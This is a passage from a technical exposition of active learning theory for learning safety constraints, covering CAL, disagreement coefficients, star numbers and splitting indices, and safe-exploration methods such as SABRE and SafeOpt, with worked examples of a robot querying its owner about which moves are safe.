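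Third, all survivors now belong to B(f*, p/(2θ)). By the definition of θ, the disagreement region of that set has probability at most θ · p/(2θ) = p/2. The survivors' disagreement region lies inside it, so the k draws have cut the region's probability at least in half.

CAL may request fewer than k labels during such a round. The disagreement region shrinks as labels come in, so some later draws can land where the remaining candidates already agree. CAL infers the labels of those draws, and the passive guarantee holds whether labels are inferred or requested.

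The region begins with probability at most 1, so log₂(1/ε) rounds, rounded up, bring it down to ε. Each round can fail with probability δ', and setting δ' to δ divided by the number of rounds keeps the total chance of failure below δ. The number of labels is then on the order of

θ · (d log θ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) · log(1/ε),

or roughly θ · d · log(1/ε), where a passive learner needs about d/ε. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) presents CAL in explicit rounds of this kind and draws the same conclusion for finite classes: the dependence on ε improves exponentially as long as θ is finite.

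Hanneke states the result the other way round, as an error after a given number of labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate that CAL returns after n labels has error at most

2 · exp(−n / (12θ(d ln(22θ) + ln(3n/δ)))).

The passive bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas this bound falls almost exponentially in n, though its decline can be very slow to start if θ or d is large.

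The argument bounds the whole disagreement region as well as the error of each surviving candidate. This matters for safety because, with high probability, the agent has a certified verdict on all but a fraction ε of states. The passive guarantee covers each survivor separately, so to get the same result from it, a passive learner has to reduce every survivor's error to ε/θ. That takes about θ times as many labels, or slightly more.

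### What the bounds come to in numbers

Half-spaces through the origin in 10 dimensions have VC dimension 10, and θ is at most 10 when states are uniform on the sphere. The bounds below use δ = 0.05 and Blumer and colleagues' constants throughout.

| ε | Rounds | CAL: at most ε of states in doubt | Passive: at most ε of states in doubt | Passive: each survivor's error at most ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
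| 1% | 7 | 90,000 | 1.1 million | 83,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 128,000 | 14 million | 1.1 million |
| 0.01% | 14 | 180,000 | 162 million | 14 million |

At ε = 1%, CAL's label bound is slightly worse than the passive bound for error. The comparison is a little unfair to CAL, because its figure also limits the share of states in doubt. To limit only the error to 1%, four rounds and about 51,000 labels are enough. Even so, an exponential improvement in ε can save few labels at 99% accuracy, because the factor θ log θ offsets most of the gain. The advantage appears at higher accuracies, where each tenfold reduction in ε adds three or four rounds of about 13,000 labels each to CAL's figure but multiplies the passive figures by more than ten.

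These figures are upper bounds, so the number of labels needed in practice may be much lower. Hanneke's proof uses a sharper passive bound, which would reduce the 90,000 to about 38,000, and the passive bounds shrink in a similar way. In the corridor, where the candidates are thresholds with d = 1 and θ = 2, the halving argument guarantees an uncertain share of 0.02% after about 2,400 labels, while CAL gets there with about 19 on average. Most of the difference is because the general bound must cover the worst class with the same d and θ and must hold with 95% probability, whereas the 19 is an average.

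CAL requests fewer labels than a passive learner, but it must draw just as many states to reach a given version space. As the disagreement region shrinks, CAL draws more states between label requests. Once the region contains 0.02% of states, it draws an average of 5,000 states for each label it requests. If the states are stored photographs, this takes only computing time. It is a greater burden for a robot that has to travel to each state. The states the robot meets also depend on how it moves, so the assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution needs separate treatment.

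The learner can also use unlabelled states to estimate the size of the disagreement region without asking for any labels, because whether a state is in the region depends only on V. If it holds V fixed, draws 300 fresh states and finds that all of them are certified, it can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of states are still in doubt. This test does not require knowing θ, which depends on the unknown f*, and it lets the owner find out when the questions can stop without relying on a bound.

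### Counting the labels that matter

The halving argument uses the distribution of states to predict how many labels CAL requests. Wiener and colleagues instead use the labels themselves. Their measure is n̂, the size of the version space compression set, which is the smallest subset of the labels that gives the same version space as all of them. In the corridor, n̂ is at most 2.

The labels that CAL requests produce the full version space, so it must request at least n̂ labels, whatever the order of the draws.

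The other half generalizes the 2/n argument. Call a labelled state indispensable if the version space would grow without its label. This happens exactly when the state lies in the disagreement region left by all the other labels. Every compression set must contain every indispensable state, so there can be at most n̂ of them. Since each of the m states is equally likely to have arrived last, the chance that the last one is indispensable is at most the average value of n̂ divided by m. But CAL asks about the last state precisely when it is indispensable. If n̂ never exceeds some number N, the expected number of questions over m draws is therefore at most

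N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m),

which is roughly N · ln m.

Intervals are an example of a class where n̂ varies. Until the first safe label, every label is needed, because each "unsafe" rules out a tiny safe stretch at that position that no other label rules out. After the first safe label, four labels determine the version space: the two outermost safe positions and the nearest unsafe position on each side. If a tenth of the corridor is safe, the first safe position turns up after about ten draws on average. Over 10,000 draws, the expected number of questions is at most 48, of which about 9 are used to find a safe position and the other 39 to locate the two ends.

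The disagreement coefficient for this problem is 10 because it covers the early stage, when a safe stretch could be anywhere. The size of the compression set drops to 4 as soon as that stage ends, so it distinguishes the early stage from the later one.

These are averages. For a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, Wiener and colleagues use the fact that n̂ of the labelled states determine the whole disagreement region, and that none of the m labelled states lies inside it. A large region would be unlikely to escape all m draws, and there are only so many ways to choose n̂ states out of m. They conclude that the region's probability is at most

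(10 n̂ ln(em/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ)) / m.

In his later paper on refined error bounds, Hanneke removes the logarithm that multiplies n̂. His proof uses the fact that the region can only shrink, and his version of n̂ is the largest value so far. Adding up the region's probability over successive draws then gives the number of labels CAL requests.

Wiener and colleagues prove that n̂ and θ each limit the other, so the two measures agree up to a factor of about d and some logarithms. With high probability, n̂ is at most on the order of θ · d times logarithmic factors. In the other direction, take the bound that n̂ stays within, with probability 95%, in samples of up to about 1/r0 states. θ(r0) is at most 16 times that bound or 512, whichever is larger.

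Because of this agreement, we can say exactly when CAL gives an exponential saving. Suppose that d is finite and that a passive learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, as it usually does. Then the number of labels CAL needs grows no faster than a fixed power of log(1/ε) if and only if θ(r0) grows no faster than a fixed power of log(1/r0), or equivalently, n̂ grows no faster than a fixed power of log m. Other active learners may still achieve an exponential saving when CAL does not.

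Bounds based on θ can overstate the number of labels CAL uses by a factor of d, while bounds based on n̂ are tight up to logarithmic factors. Wiener and colleagues use n̂ to improve the known results for linear boundaries when the states come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and for rectangles when the coordinates are independent. But n̂ depends on the labels, so a designer cannot calculate it from unlabelled states alone. θ is often easier to work out from the geometry, as with the band around the equator. Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is the largest possible value of both n̂ and θ, so their worst cases are the same.

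## When does this save few labels or none?

CAL saves labels when the disagreement region shrinks quickly. When unsafe states are rare, which is the case that matters most for safety, the region barely shrinks until the learner finds one, and finding it can take as many labels as passive learning would.

### A hazard covering 0.1% of states

Suppose the robot's corridor has a single hole in the floor, so moving forward is unsafe from position a to position b and safe everywhere else. The candidate class F contains every interval of unsafe positions, however short, so its VC dimension is 2. The hole covers 0.1% of the states the robot draws, but the learner doesn't know where it is or how wide it is.

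The first label is almost certainly "safe". As with the intervals in the previous section, a very short hole around any other position still fits the labels, so every unlabelled position stays in the disagreement region, even after 500 "safe" labels. Until it finds the hole, CAL therefore requests a label for every state it draws, as a passive learner does. Each state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, so finding the hole takes 1,000 labels on average, with a 1 in 20 chance of needing about 3,000 or more.

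The problem is easy after the first "unsafe" label, because every surviving candidate then has a hole containing that position, and each edge of the hole is a separate threshold problem. By the same counting argument as before, over 100,000 draws CAL requests about 1,000 labels to find the hole and on average at most 21 more to locate its edges. A passive learner would use 100,000 labels to get the same version space. CAL saves about 99% of these, all of them after it has found the hole.

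Choosing questions more cleverly hardly shortens the search. Dasgupta gives the argument in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005). Divide the corridor into 1,000 stretches that each cover 0.1% of states, and suppose the hole fills one of them, chosen at random. A "safe" label rules out only the stretch it falls in, so any learner has to query about half of the stretches to identify the right one with probability at least one half. Checking them in order takes about 500 labels on average, and CAL takes only about twice as many. If the hole covered one state in a million, either method would take hundreds of thousands of labels.

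A rule can have a low error rate and still miss the hole. One that calls every state safe is 99.9% accurate, so a designer who asked only for 99% accuracy could stop before the owner had labelled anything.

A cautious agent also gives up many safe actions during the search. Until the robot finds the hole, it may move forward only at the exact positions the owner has already labelled, even though 99.9% of the doubtful states are safe. In the earlier interval example, most of the doubtful states were unsafe, so the agent lost little by avoiding them.

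### The star number

The search is slow because each question can rule out only a few of the many places where the hole could be. The star number, which came up earlier as the worst-case value of the disagreement coefficient θ, measures how bad this can get for a given class. It is the largest s for which there are points x₁, …, x_s and candidates f₀, f₁, …, f_s such that each fᵢ differs from f₀ at xᵢ and agrees with f₀ at all the other points. If such sets exist for every s, the star number is infinite. The name comes from picturing f₀ at the centre with a spoke to each fᵢ. If f₀ gives the correct label at all the points, each label rules out only one fᵢ.

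Hanneke and Yang work out the star number for several familiar classes.

| Candidates | Star number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 2 | of any three points, two are on the same side of the threshold, and changing the label of the farther one also changes the nearer one |
| Intervals at least w wide, on a corridor of length 1 | between 2/w and 2/w + 2, rounded down | an interval centred on one point misses its neighbours if they are slightly more than w/2 away |
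| Intervals of any width | infinite | a tiny interval can contain any one point and miss the rest |
| Rectangles | infinite | a tiny rectangle can do the same |
| Half-spaces in two or more dimensions | infinite | a straight line can cut any one point off a set of points on a circle |

θ can be as large as s. If each of the s points has probability 1/s and f₀ is the true function, then each fᵢ has error 1/s. Together, the fᵢ disagree with f₀ on all s points, so θ is at least s. Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest value of θ(ε) over all distributions and true functions is the smaller of s and 1/ε.

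The same set of points limits every learner, not just CAL. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) uses a version of the argument that compares the learner with a copy that receives f₀'s label for every query. The two make the same queries until the real learner queries a point where the true function differs from f₀. A learner that makes only a few queries will probably miss every such point, and if it does, it returns the same answer whether the true function is f₀ or one of the others.

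From arguments of this kind, Hanneke and Yang derive bounds on the number of labels that the best possible learner needs in the realizable case, when it must cope with every distribution and every f* in F. For an infinite class and constant factors aside, the number is at least the largest of

min(s, 1/ε), d and log(1/ε),

and at most

min(s, d/ε, s·d/log s) · log(1/ε).

If the star number s is finite, the number of labels needed grows only like log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. If s is infinite, it grows at least as fast as 1/ε, the same rate as in passive learning. Active learning therefore gives an asymptotic saving for every distribution exactly when s is finite. Rectangles, half-spaces and most other classes a designer would think of using have infinite star numbers.

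Even a finite star number can be too large to help. If the designer knows that the hole is at least 0.1% of the corridor's length, s is about 2,000. The lower bound is then 1/ε for any ε above about 0.05%, so in the worst case active learning saves little in that range.

The two bounds differ, and Hanneke and Yang show that some classes match the upper bound and others match the lower. For example, the class of all rules that mark at most d individual states as unsafe needs as many labels as the upper bound allows, up to logarithmic factors. In this class, a learner that finds one unsafe state learns nothing about where the others are.

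An infinite star number rules out a saving in the worst case, but many distributions still allow one, as the earlier example of half-spaces through the origin shows.

### Asking more informative questions

CAL can also be wasteful on problems where a large saving is possible, because it treats all doubtful states alike.

Dasgupta gives an example in which this makes a big difference. The states lie on a circle, and the true boundary is a straight line that cuts off a small unsafe arc. Finding the arc takes about as many labels as finding the hole in the corridor. Suppose a small fraction τ of states come from a second circle, which every candidate boundary divides exactly in half. A binary search on the second circle finds where the true boundary crosses it, and the middle of its unsafe half shows where the arc on the first circle must be. Two more binary searches find the ends of the arc.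 The procedure takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels.

CAL would use up labels on the first circle while waiting for states from the second to appear. A more selective learner requests no labels on the first circle until labels from the second have narrowed down where to query, but it must draw at least about 1/τ unlabelled states. Drawing that many is easy if the states are stored photographs. If a robot has to travel to each state, the travel might take more effort than the saved labels would have.

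Dasgupta's **splitting index** accounts for both the number of labels and the number of unlabeled states the learner needs. Consider pairs of candidates that differ on more than a fraction ε of states. The learner cannot be sure of its accuracy while both members of such a pair remain, so it must eliminate at least one member of every pair. A state ρ-splits a set of pairs if, whichever label it gets, that label eliminates at least one member of at least a fraction ρ of the pairs. A set of candidates is (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable if, for every finite collection of these pairs, at least a fraction τ of states ρ-split it.

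Roughly, 1/ρ sets the number of labels needed and 1/τ the number of unlabelled states. If a set of candidates is not (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable, any learner that reaches error ε on all of them with more than 75% confidence needs at least 1/ρ labels or at least 1/τ unlabelled states. *Diameter-Based Active Learning* (2017) gives Dasgupta's upper bound as about (d/ρ) · log²(1/ε) labels, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors.

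For thresholds, ρ is 1/2. Suppose we sort the pairs by their lower threshold and query a state just above the median lower threshold. Every lower threshold in the first half of the list labels this state unsafe, so a "safe" answer rules out those thresholds and removes their pairs. Every upper threshold in the second half labels it safe, so an "unsafe" answer removes the pairs in that half. Either answer therefore removes at least half of the pairs.

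In the corridor with a hole, ρ is about ε while the hole could still be anywhere, and active learning has no advantage. Once the learner has narrowed the candidates to those close to a true hole that covers more than 4ε of states, ρ is at least 1/32, however small ε is.

For half-spaces through the origin with states uniform on a sphere, Dasgupta shows that ρ is 1/8 in any number of dimensions, for small enough ε. The number of labels is then proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors, while the guarantee for CAL has an extra factor of about √n from θ. But Dasgupta's algorithm, which is meant to prove the bound, has to compare all the pairs in a very large collection of candidates, and he calls it "hopelessly intractable".

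**Margin-based querying.** For linear boundaries through the origin there is a practical alternative, which *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) analyses. The learner starts with a batch of random labels and then works in rounds:

1. Find any boundary that fits all the labels so far.
2. Draw unlabelled states and discard those further than a cut-off distance from this boundary.
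3. Request labels for the rest until the round has its quota.
4. Halve the cut-off distance and repeat.

The guarantee covers isotropic log-concave distributions, a family that includes the standard Gaussian. (Isotropic means centred on the origin with the same spread in every direction.) The total number of labels is on the order of

(n + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε).

This is better than the guarantee for CAL because the band of states near the boundary is narrower than the disagreement region. A slightly tilted boundary can be wrong about states far from the true boundary, but in high dimensions nearly all of its errors are close to the true boundary. CAL also queries the distant states, since some boundary still consistent with the labels might be wrong there. In n dimensions, the disagreement region is about √n times as wide as the band, or about 32 times as wide when n is 1,000.

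Skipping doubtful states does little harm here, even for an agent that needs certified verdicts. The learner may pick any boundary that fits the labels, so the guarantee has to hold for every such boundary. The learner can therefore certify all but a fraction ε of states, as a passive learner can, by continuing until the error is ε/θ. If θ is 100, the upper limit given earlier for 1,000 dimensions, this takes about seven extra rounds.

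*Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms under S-Concave Distributions* (2017) extends the method to a broader family of distributions, including some that produce extreme values much more often. The number of labels the method needs still grows exponentially more slowly with 1/ε than in passive learning.

All of these gains are for boundaries that pass through the centre of the distribution, which leave a substantial share of the states on each side. If the boundary may lie anywhere, it can cut off just a fraction ε of the states, and every rule for choosing questions then needs at least about 1/ε labels, by Dasgupta's lower bound.

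### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a state through a series of simple tests, such as "is the obstacle less than 40 cm away?". People can read the tree, which makes it an attractive form for a safety function. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bounds on the disagreement coefficient of decision trees.

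In one case, N data points fill a regular grid and the decision trees have height at most h. If no path from the root to a leaf tests the same feature twice, θ is at most on the order of (ln N)^h, so the number of labels grows only like a power of ln N.

Both assumptions limit where a tree can mark a small region as unsafe. A path that tests each feature at most once can bound a feature from above or below, but not both. In two dimensions with two tests, a small unsafe region must therefore lie against the edge of the grid.

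- **If a path may test a feature twice,** the tree can mark a single column of the grid, with one test for each side. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, each column contains 0.1% of the data and the columns together cover everything, so θ is at least 1,000. For any N distinct points in k dimensions, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues show that θ is at least on the order of N^(1/k).
- **If the points are not on a grid,** θ can be as large as N. Suppose they all lie on a diagonal line, where every feature has the same value. The tests "first feature at most 7" and "second feature at least 7" then isolate the single point at 7, although the path tests each feature only once.

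Both cases are hard for the same reason as the hole in the corridor. The true tree might label everything safe, and a great many other trees differ from it only in one small place.

The favourable bound also guarantees a real saving only for very shallow trees. For a million points and trees of height 5, (ln N)^h is about 500,000, while θ can never exceed a million. The grid assumption is also strong for a robot, because its sensor readings tend to be correlated, as the features are on the diagonal line. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues relax it somewhat by letting some points count for more than others, up to a fixed ratio, but the points must still form a grid.

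### Finding a good rule without being able to tell

The lower bounds so far apply to a learner that must be accurate for every possible f* after a fixed number of labels. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) argue that this requirement makes active learning look worse than it is. They distinguish the number of labels needed to find a good classifier from the number needed to find one and also prove that it is good. The two numbers are usually about the same in passive learning but can be very different in active learning.

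In the corridor, their learner queries random positions until it finds an unsafe one. It then runs a binary search for each edge and returns the smallest hole that fits the unsafe labels. If it has found no unsafe position, it returns "no hole". If the hole covers a fraction w of states, the learner finds it after about 1/w labels and then needs on the order of log(1/ε) more. Since w is fixed for any particular hole, the total grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. If there is no hole, the learner's answer is correct before its first query.

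A learner still needs on the order of 1/ε labels to prove that no hole covers more than ε of the states.

Balcan and colleagues show that the first half of this example generalizes. For any class with finite VC dimension, any distribution and any passive learning algorithm, there is an active algorithm that needs a vanishing fraction of the passive algorithm's labels as ε shrinks. The same active algorithm does this for every f* on which the passive algorithm's label requirement grows without limit. In particular, the number of labels it needs always grows more slowly than 1/ε. Their construction requires the distribution of states to be known. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* removes that condition with a general method for turning any passive algorithm into a better active one.

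How much better depends on the class. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), fix the distribution and the true function, and ask how fast the error can fall as the number of labels m increases. They prove that every class falls into one of four groups:

- the error can fall as fast as one likes, as for thresholds on the whole numbers;
- it falls exponentially, like e^(−m), as for thresholds and intervals on the real line;
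- it falls faster than 1/m, but for some distributions only barely, as for half-spaces;
- it can fall arbitrarily slowly, as for the class of all possible functions.

Intervals are in the exponential group even though their star number is infinite, because one label inside the true interval reduces the problem to finding two thresholds. The star number of the surviving candidates is then 4. A passive learner's error on intervals falls only as 1/m.

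These rates contain constants that depend on the distribution and on f*, and those constants account for the labels needed for the search. The exponential decline starts after about 1,000 labels if the hole covers 0.1% of states, and after about a million if it covers a millionth. The theorem holds in both cases, but an owner can't use it to work out how long to keep labelling.

### Why a certificate costs more

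A robot could be in either of two corridors, one with no hole and one with a hole covering 0.1% of states. In the second corridor, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random labels are all "safe". The learner then sees only "safe" labels, as it would in the first corridor, and gives the same answer, "no hole", which is correct in the first corridor but dangerous in the second. The asymptotic results treat the first corridor as solved from the start, but the owner needs to know which corridor the robot is in.

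Hanneke calls an algorithm self-verifying if it determines for itself how many labels it needs to reach a given accuracy. For some true functions and distributions, no self-verifying active learner can do better than passive learning. An agent that acts only on certified verdicts faces the same obstacle, since it can use a rule only where the labels prove that rule correct. The faster rates therefore help it little.

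The owner could settle for a statistical guarantee. If about 3,000 randomly chosen states are all labelled "safe", the owner can be 95% confident that the hole covers less than 0.1% of states. But every unlabelled state is still uncertified, and a robot that passes through 10,000 such states a day could enter a hole of nearly that size about ten times a day.

The designer can save labels by ruling out some candidates in advance. If every hole is at least 10 cm wide and the corridor is 10 metres long, about 100 evenly spaced "safe" labels certify the whole corridor, because no hole fits between two of them. The learner has to be able to choose those positions, or wait until it has drawn states close enough to each of them.

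The owner can also skip the search by showing the robot one unsafe state at the start. An owner who knows where the stairs are can photograph the top step, and the learner then only has to find the edges. This works if the stairs are the only hazard. If there may be a second one elsewhere, the learner has to search for it from scratch.

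## How can an agent settle uncertain states without taking an unsafe action?

The learners described so far received their states from a fixed source and only had to choose which ones to ask about. A robot has to find its own states, and it can damage itself on the way. Bennett and colleagues designed SABRE (safe binary-feedback reinforcement learning) for this problem and published it at AISTATS in 2023. The method works because an agent can ask about an action without taking it. A robot at the top of the stairs can photograph them, turn back, and later ask its owner whether driving forward would have been safe.

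### The problem and its assumptions

The agent acts in episodes of H steps. Each episode starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. This move can be random, with probabilities that the agent does not know and that depend only on the current state and action. As before, the agent can query the oracle only between episodes, and only about states it has already observed.

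The agent must never take an unsafe action, even in training. After training, it must return a safe policy whose average reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. It should also need far fewer labels than episodes. According to Bennett and colleagues, earlier methods could not provably meet all three requirements. Some assumed that the designer already knew the safety function, some needed numeric measurements of safety, and some relied on a person who watched every action and could step in.

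SABRE's safety depends on two assumptions introduced earlier. The first is that f* belongs to the candidate class F, which lets the agent judge whole policies in advance. The agent certifies a policy as safe if every surviving candidate permits every action the policy takes.

The second assumption is that the agent knows one safe policy from the start, such as "don't move", so the set of certified policies is never empty. This holds even before the first label, when the candidates may disagree about every action.

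The second assumption is stronger than it looks. If the fallback is safe everywhere, then every state has at least one safe action, which is how *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) describes the assumption. A safe action can therefore never lead to a state in which every option is unsafe. If driving onto a wet ramp makes a fall unavoidable, the owner has to label that action unsafe, even though the damage comes several steps later. The 2024 paper addresses this difficulty with an algorithm that also learns from binary labels in an environment with random transitions, but is designed to keep the agent safe from the current step to the end of the episode.

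SABRE also uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as a black box. This algorithm takes a reward function, a set of permitted policies, an accuracy and a failure probability. With probability at least one minus the failure probability, it returns a policy within the given accuracy of the best permitted one. It follows only permitted policies while it learns.

Few existing algorithms accept such a restriction, so Bennett and colleagues treat the algorithm as a black box and put a filter between it and the environment. The filter replaces every uncertified action with the fallback policy's action. The black box therefore learns in a slightly different environment, where some actions have the same effect as the fallback. Its guarantee still applies if it can handle this altered environment, as it can for every type of environment they analyse. The filter wastes some effort because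 the black box has to compare several actions that do the same thing. Their own implementation instead removes the uncertified actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

### Why CAL is not enough

CAL's guarantees hold for states drawn independently from one distribution. But the states an agent visits depend on its policy, which changes as the agent learns.

Suppose the robot follows "don't move" and asks about every doubtful action it observes. It only sees its starting position, so after a few labels none of the states it draws are in the disagreement region, and by CAL's measure it has nothing left to learn. But it would still meet doubtful states in every episode if it followed a policy that drives to the kitchen.

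The robot has to start from the actions it already knows are safe. Labels certify some actions, and those actions take the robot to new states, where it can ask for more labels. It cannot first collect the states that a good policy would visit, because it would have to follow that policy to reach them, and it may not do so until it has certified the policy's actions.

### What a numeric measurement adds

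Working outwards from known safe states is easier when the feedback is a number rather than a binary label. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this in their first figure, the earlier example in which states lie on a line and the safety value is linear. Suppose the true value at position s is 0.6 − s, and the action is safe where the value is not negative. Exact readings of 0.5 at position 0.1 and 0.4 at position 0.2 determine the function. The agent then knows that the action is safe up to 0.6, although it has never been past 0.2. With binary labels it would learn only that both positions are safe, and every threshold from 0.2 upwards would still be possible.

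The robot can also tell from numeric readings that it is approaching the edge, because they fall as it gets closer, whereas a binary label is the same one centimetre from the edge as ten metres away.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses this extra information. SafeOpt looks for the best option in a set without trying any whose value is below a safety threshold h. In one of the paper's applications, the options are patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, and some patterns would be painful. SafeOpt starts from a few options known to be safe and assumes that the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, so similar options have similar values.

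Each trial gives a noisy reading. SafeOpt combines the readings with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which supplies a range of plausible values for every option. Let l(x) be the lower end of the range at a safe option x, and d(x, x') the distance from x to an untried option x'. SafeOpt certifies x' as safe if

l(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.

For example, let h = 0 and L = 2 per metre. If the lower end of the range is 0.6 at some position, everything within 30 cm of it is safe. At the edge of that stretch, the lower end might be only 0.2, which certifies another 10 cm. The steps get shorter as the value approaches the threshold. SafeOpt tries the option with the widest range among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to the settings of a quadrotor's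 flight controller, where a bad choice could crash the aircraft.

In SafeOpt, trying one option does not affect which options are available next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the method to moving robots, where each action affects which states the robot can reach next. The robot enters a new state only if the state is safe and it can get there and back by safe steps. The paper tests the method on a simulated rover that explores unknown terrain. The rover needs no fallback policy, but it does need some safe starting states and must know exactly where each action will take it. SABRE's agent has a safe action in every state, so it never needs a way back, and its actions can have random and unknown effects.

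More recent work with Gaussian processes relaxes the requirement that the environment be predictable. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) estimates safety values in environments with random transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns how the environment responds to actions and switches to a backup policy, prepared in advance, only when necessary.

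SafeOpt's rule does not carry over to binary labels. The label jumps from +1 to −1 at the boundary of the safe states, so its rate of change has no useful limit L. Turchetta and colleagues give discontinuous safety values as an example where an agent without prior knowledge cannot be sure of staying safe. In SABRE, the candidate class F provides the prior knowledge that smoothness provides in SafeOpt.

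People may still find binary labels easier to give, and *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses them for that reason. Asking a labelling oracle is also safer than measuring, because SABRE's agent can ask about an unsafe action and receive the label "unsafe" without any harm. SafeOpt can measure an option only by trying it, so it has to stay on the safe side of the boundary.

### The cost of caution

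An example with a small invented house shows how the parts of the method fit together. Each episode starts in the hall and lasts 10 steps, and each move to a neighbouring place takes one step.

| Place | Reward per step | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | flat floor to the study and to the doorway |
| Study | 0.4 | flat floor to the hall |
| Doorway | 0 | flat floor to the hall; 2 cm ledge to the living room |
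| Living room | 1 | 2 cm ledge to the doorway; 4 cm ledge to the garden; 18 cm drop to the stairs |
| Garden | 0 | 4 cm ledge to the living room |

Each candidate safety function has a threshold t of zero or more, and permits a move if the ledge or drop in its way is at most t cm. The true threshold is 5 cm. All the candidates permit standing still and driving over flat floor, so the agent can certify these actions as safe before it receives any labels.

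The best safe policy drives through the doorway into the living room and spends the last eight steps there, for a total reward of 8. The best certified policy cannot cross the ledge yet, so it goes to the study, spends nine steps there and earns 3.6.

Bennett and colleagues bound this kind of loss in their Lemma 1. The limit of H × U(D) given earlier is a special case, for an agent that follows the best policy it can certify. (U(D) is the highest probability that a truly safe policy meets a doubtful state during an episode.) For any certified policy, the lemma states that

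loss against the best safe policy ≤ loss against the best certified policy + H × U(D).

The proof changes the best safe policy so that it uses the fallback in every state where some action is in doubt. In all other states the surviving candidates agree with f* about every action, so the changed policy is certified in every state. On average it earns at most H × U(D) less than the original. The best certified policy earns at least as much as the changed policy, and adding the loss against the best certified policy gives the lemma.

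Before the first label, a safe policy can reach the doorway with certainty, so U(D) = 1 and the bound is 10. The actual loss is 4.4.

To keep the total loss below ε, SABRE allows ε/2 for each term on the right. The black box keeps the loss against the best certified policy within ε/2. For the other term, the agent has to reduce U(D) to ε/(2H), which is 5% in the house with ε = 1.

### The naive method

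A simple approach based on the lemma is for the agent to pursue reward with the black-box algorithm, switch to the fallback policy whenever it reaches a doubtful state, and ask about that state afterwards. The agent never takes an unsafe action this way, because it still takes only actions that are certified or chosen by the fallback policy. Bennett and colleagues see two problems with this approach.

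One problem is that nothing in the method makes the agent reduce U(D). In the house, a robot that already knows the floor plan can work out that the study is the best place it can certify. It drives there in every episode and never observes the ledge in the doorway, so it never asks about it and the loss stays at 4.4. A robot that had to learn the floor plan would probably pass the doorway while looking around, and it would then ask. But it would reduce U(D) only as a side effect of searching for reward, and it's hard to guarantee how quickly that would happen.

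The other problem is that the method has no limit on the number of labels. The earlier counting argument for CAL depended on every state being equally likely to have arrived last. This assumption fails if the policy can change after every episode, since each new policy may take the robot to a part of the house where most actions are still in doubt.

These are gaps in what anyone can prove about the naive method, which may still work well in practice. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether the method has failure cases, and in their test it did almost as well as SABRE.

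### SABRE's two loops

SABRE separates the search for doubtful states from the search for reward. It works in N epochs, and each epoch has B iterations.

1. At the start of an epoch, fix the set of policies that the labels so far certify as safe.
2. Define an exploration reward of 1 for every state where at least one action is in doubt, and 0 for every other state. Have the black-box algorithm find a policy in the fixed set that collects nearly as much of this reward as possible.
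3. Run this policy for m episodes and record the states it meets.
4. Ask the oracle about every doubtful action in those states, and remove the candidates that contradict the answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the epoch has had B iterations. Then start the next epoch with the larger set of certified policies.

After the last epoch, the black box maximizes the real reward over all certified policies, and SABRE returns the result.

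In the house, the first epoch starts with policies that keep to the flat floor. The hall and the study have no doubtful moves, but in the doorway the candidates disagree about the 2 cm ledge. The exploration reward is therefore highest for a policy that drives to the doorway and waits there for the remaining nine steps. The reward is zero in the study, where the naive robot settled. After the episodes end, the owner labels the move over the ledge "safe". This rules out every threshold below 2 cm and certifies any other ledge up to that height, including ones the robot has never seen.

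The set of policies stays fixed until the epoch ends, so the robot does not cross the ledge yet. The policies in this set no longer reach any doubtful state, so the remaining iterations produce no questions.

In the second epoch, the set includes policies that cross the ledge. The living room has two doubtful moves, one to the garden and one down the stairs. The robot drives to the living room, waits eight steps, and observes both. The owner labels the garden move "safe" and the stairs move "unsafe". The remaining thresholds lie between 4 and 18 cm.

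By the third epoch the robot may enter the garden, but it finds nothing to ask about there. The surviving candidates still disagree about ledges higher than 4 cm and lower than 18 cm, but the house has no such ledges, so U(D) is zero. The final policy cleans the living room and earns 8. The robot has used three labels and has learned, without going down the stairs, that they are unsafe.

The second epoch was unnecessary for this reward, because the label from the first had already certified the route to the living room, and hence the best policy. U(D) was still 1 because the living room contained doubtful moves, and a state counts as doubtful under Lemma 1 even if the best policy would never use the action in question. SABRE ignores the real reward while it explores, so the owner may have to answer questions that make no difference to the robot's work. But the labels remain useful if the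 work changes. For example, if leaves blow into the garden and the owner wants them swept up, the robot needs no new labels.

### Why one epoch is not enough

U(D) is hard to reduce because it covers all truly safe policies, but the agent can follow only those it has certified. At the end of the first epoch in the house, no policy in the fixed set reached a doubtful state, yet U(D) was still 1. A robot that stopped exploring whenever its current policies no longer reached doubtful states could stop much too early.

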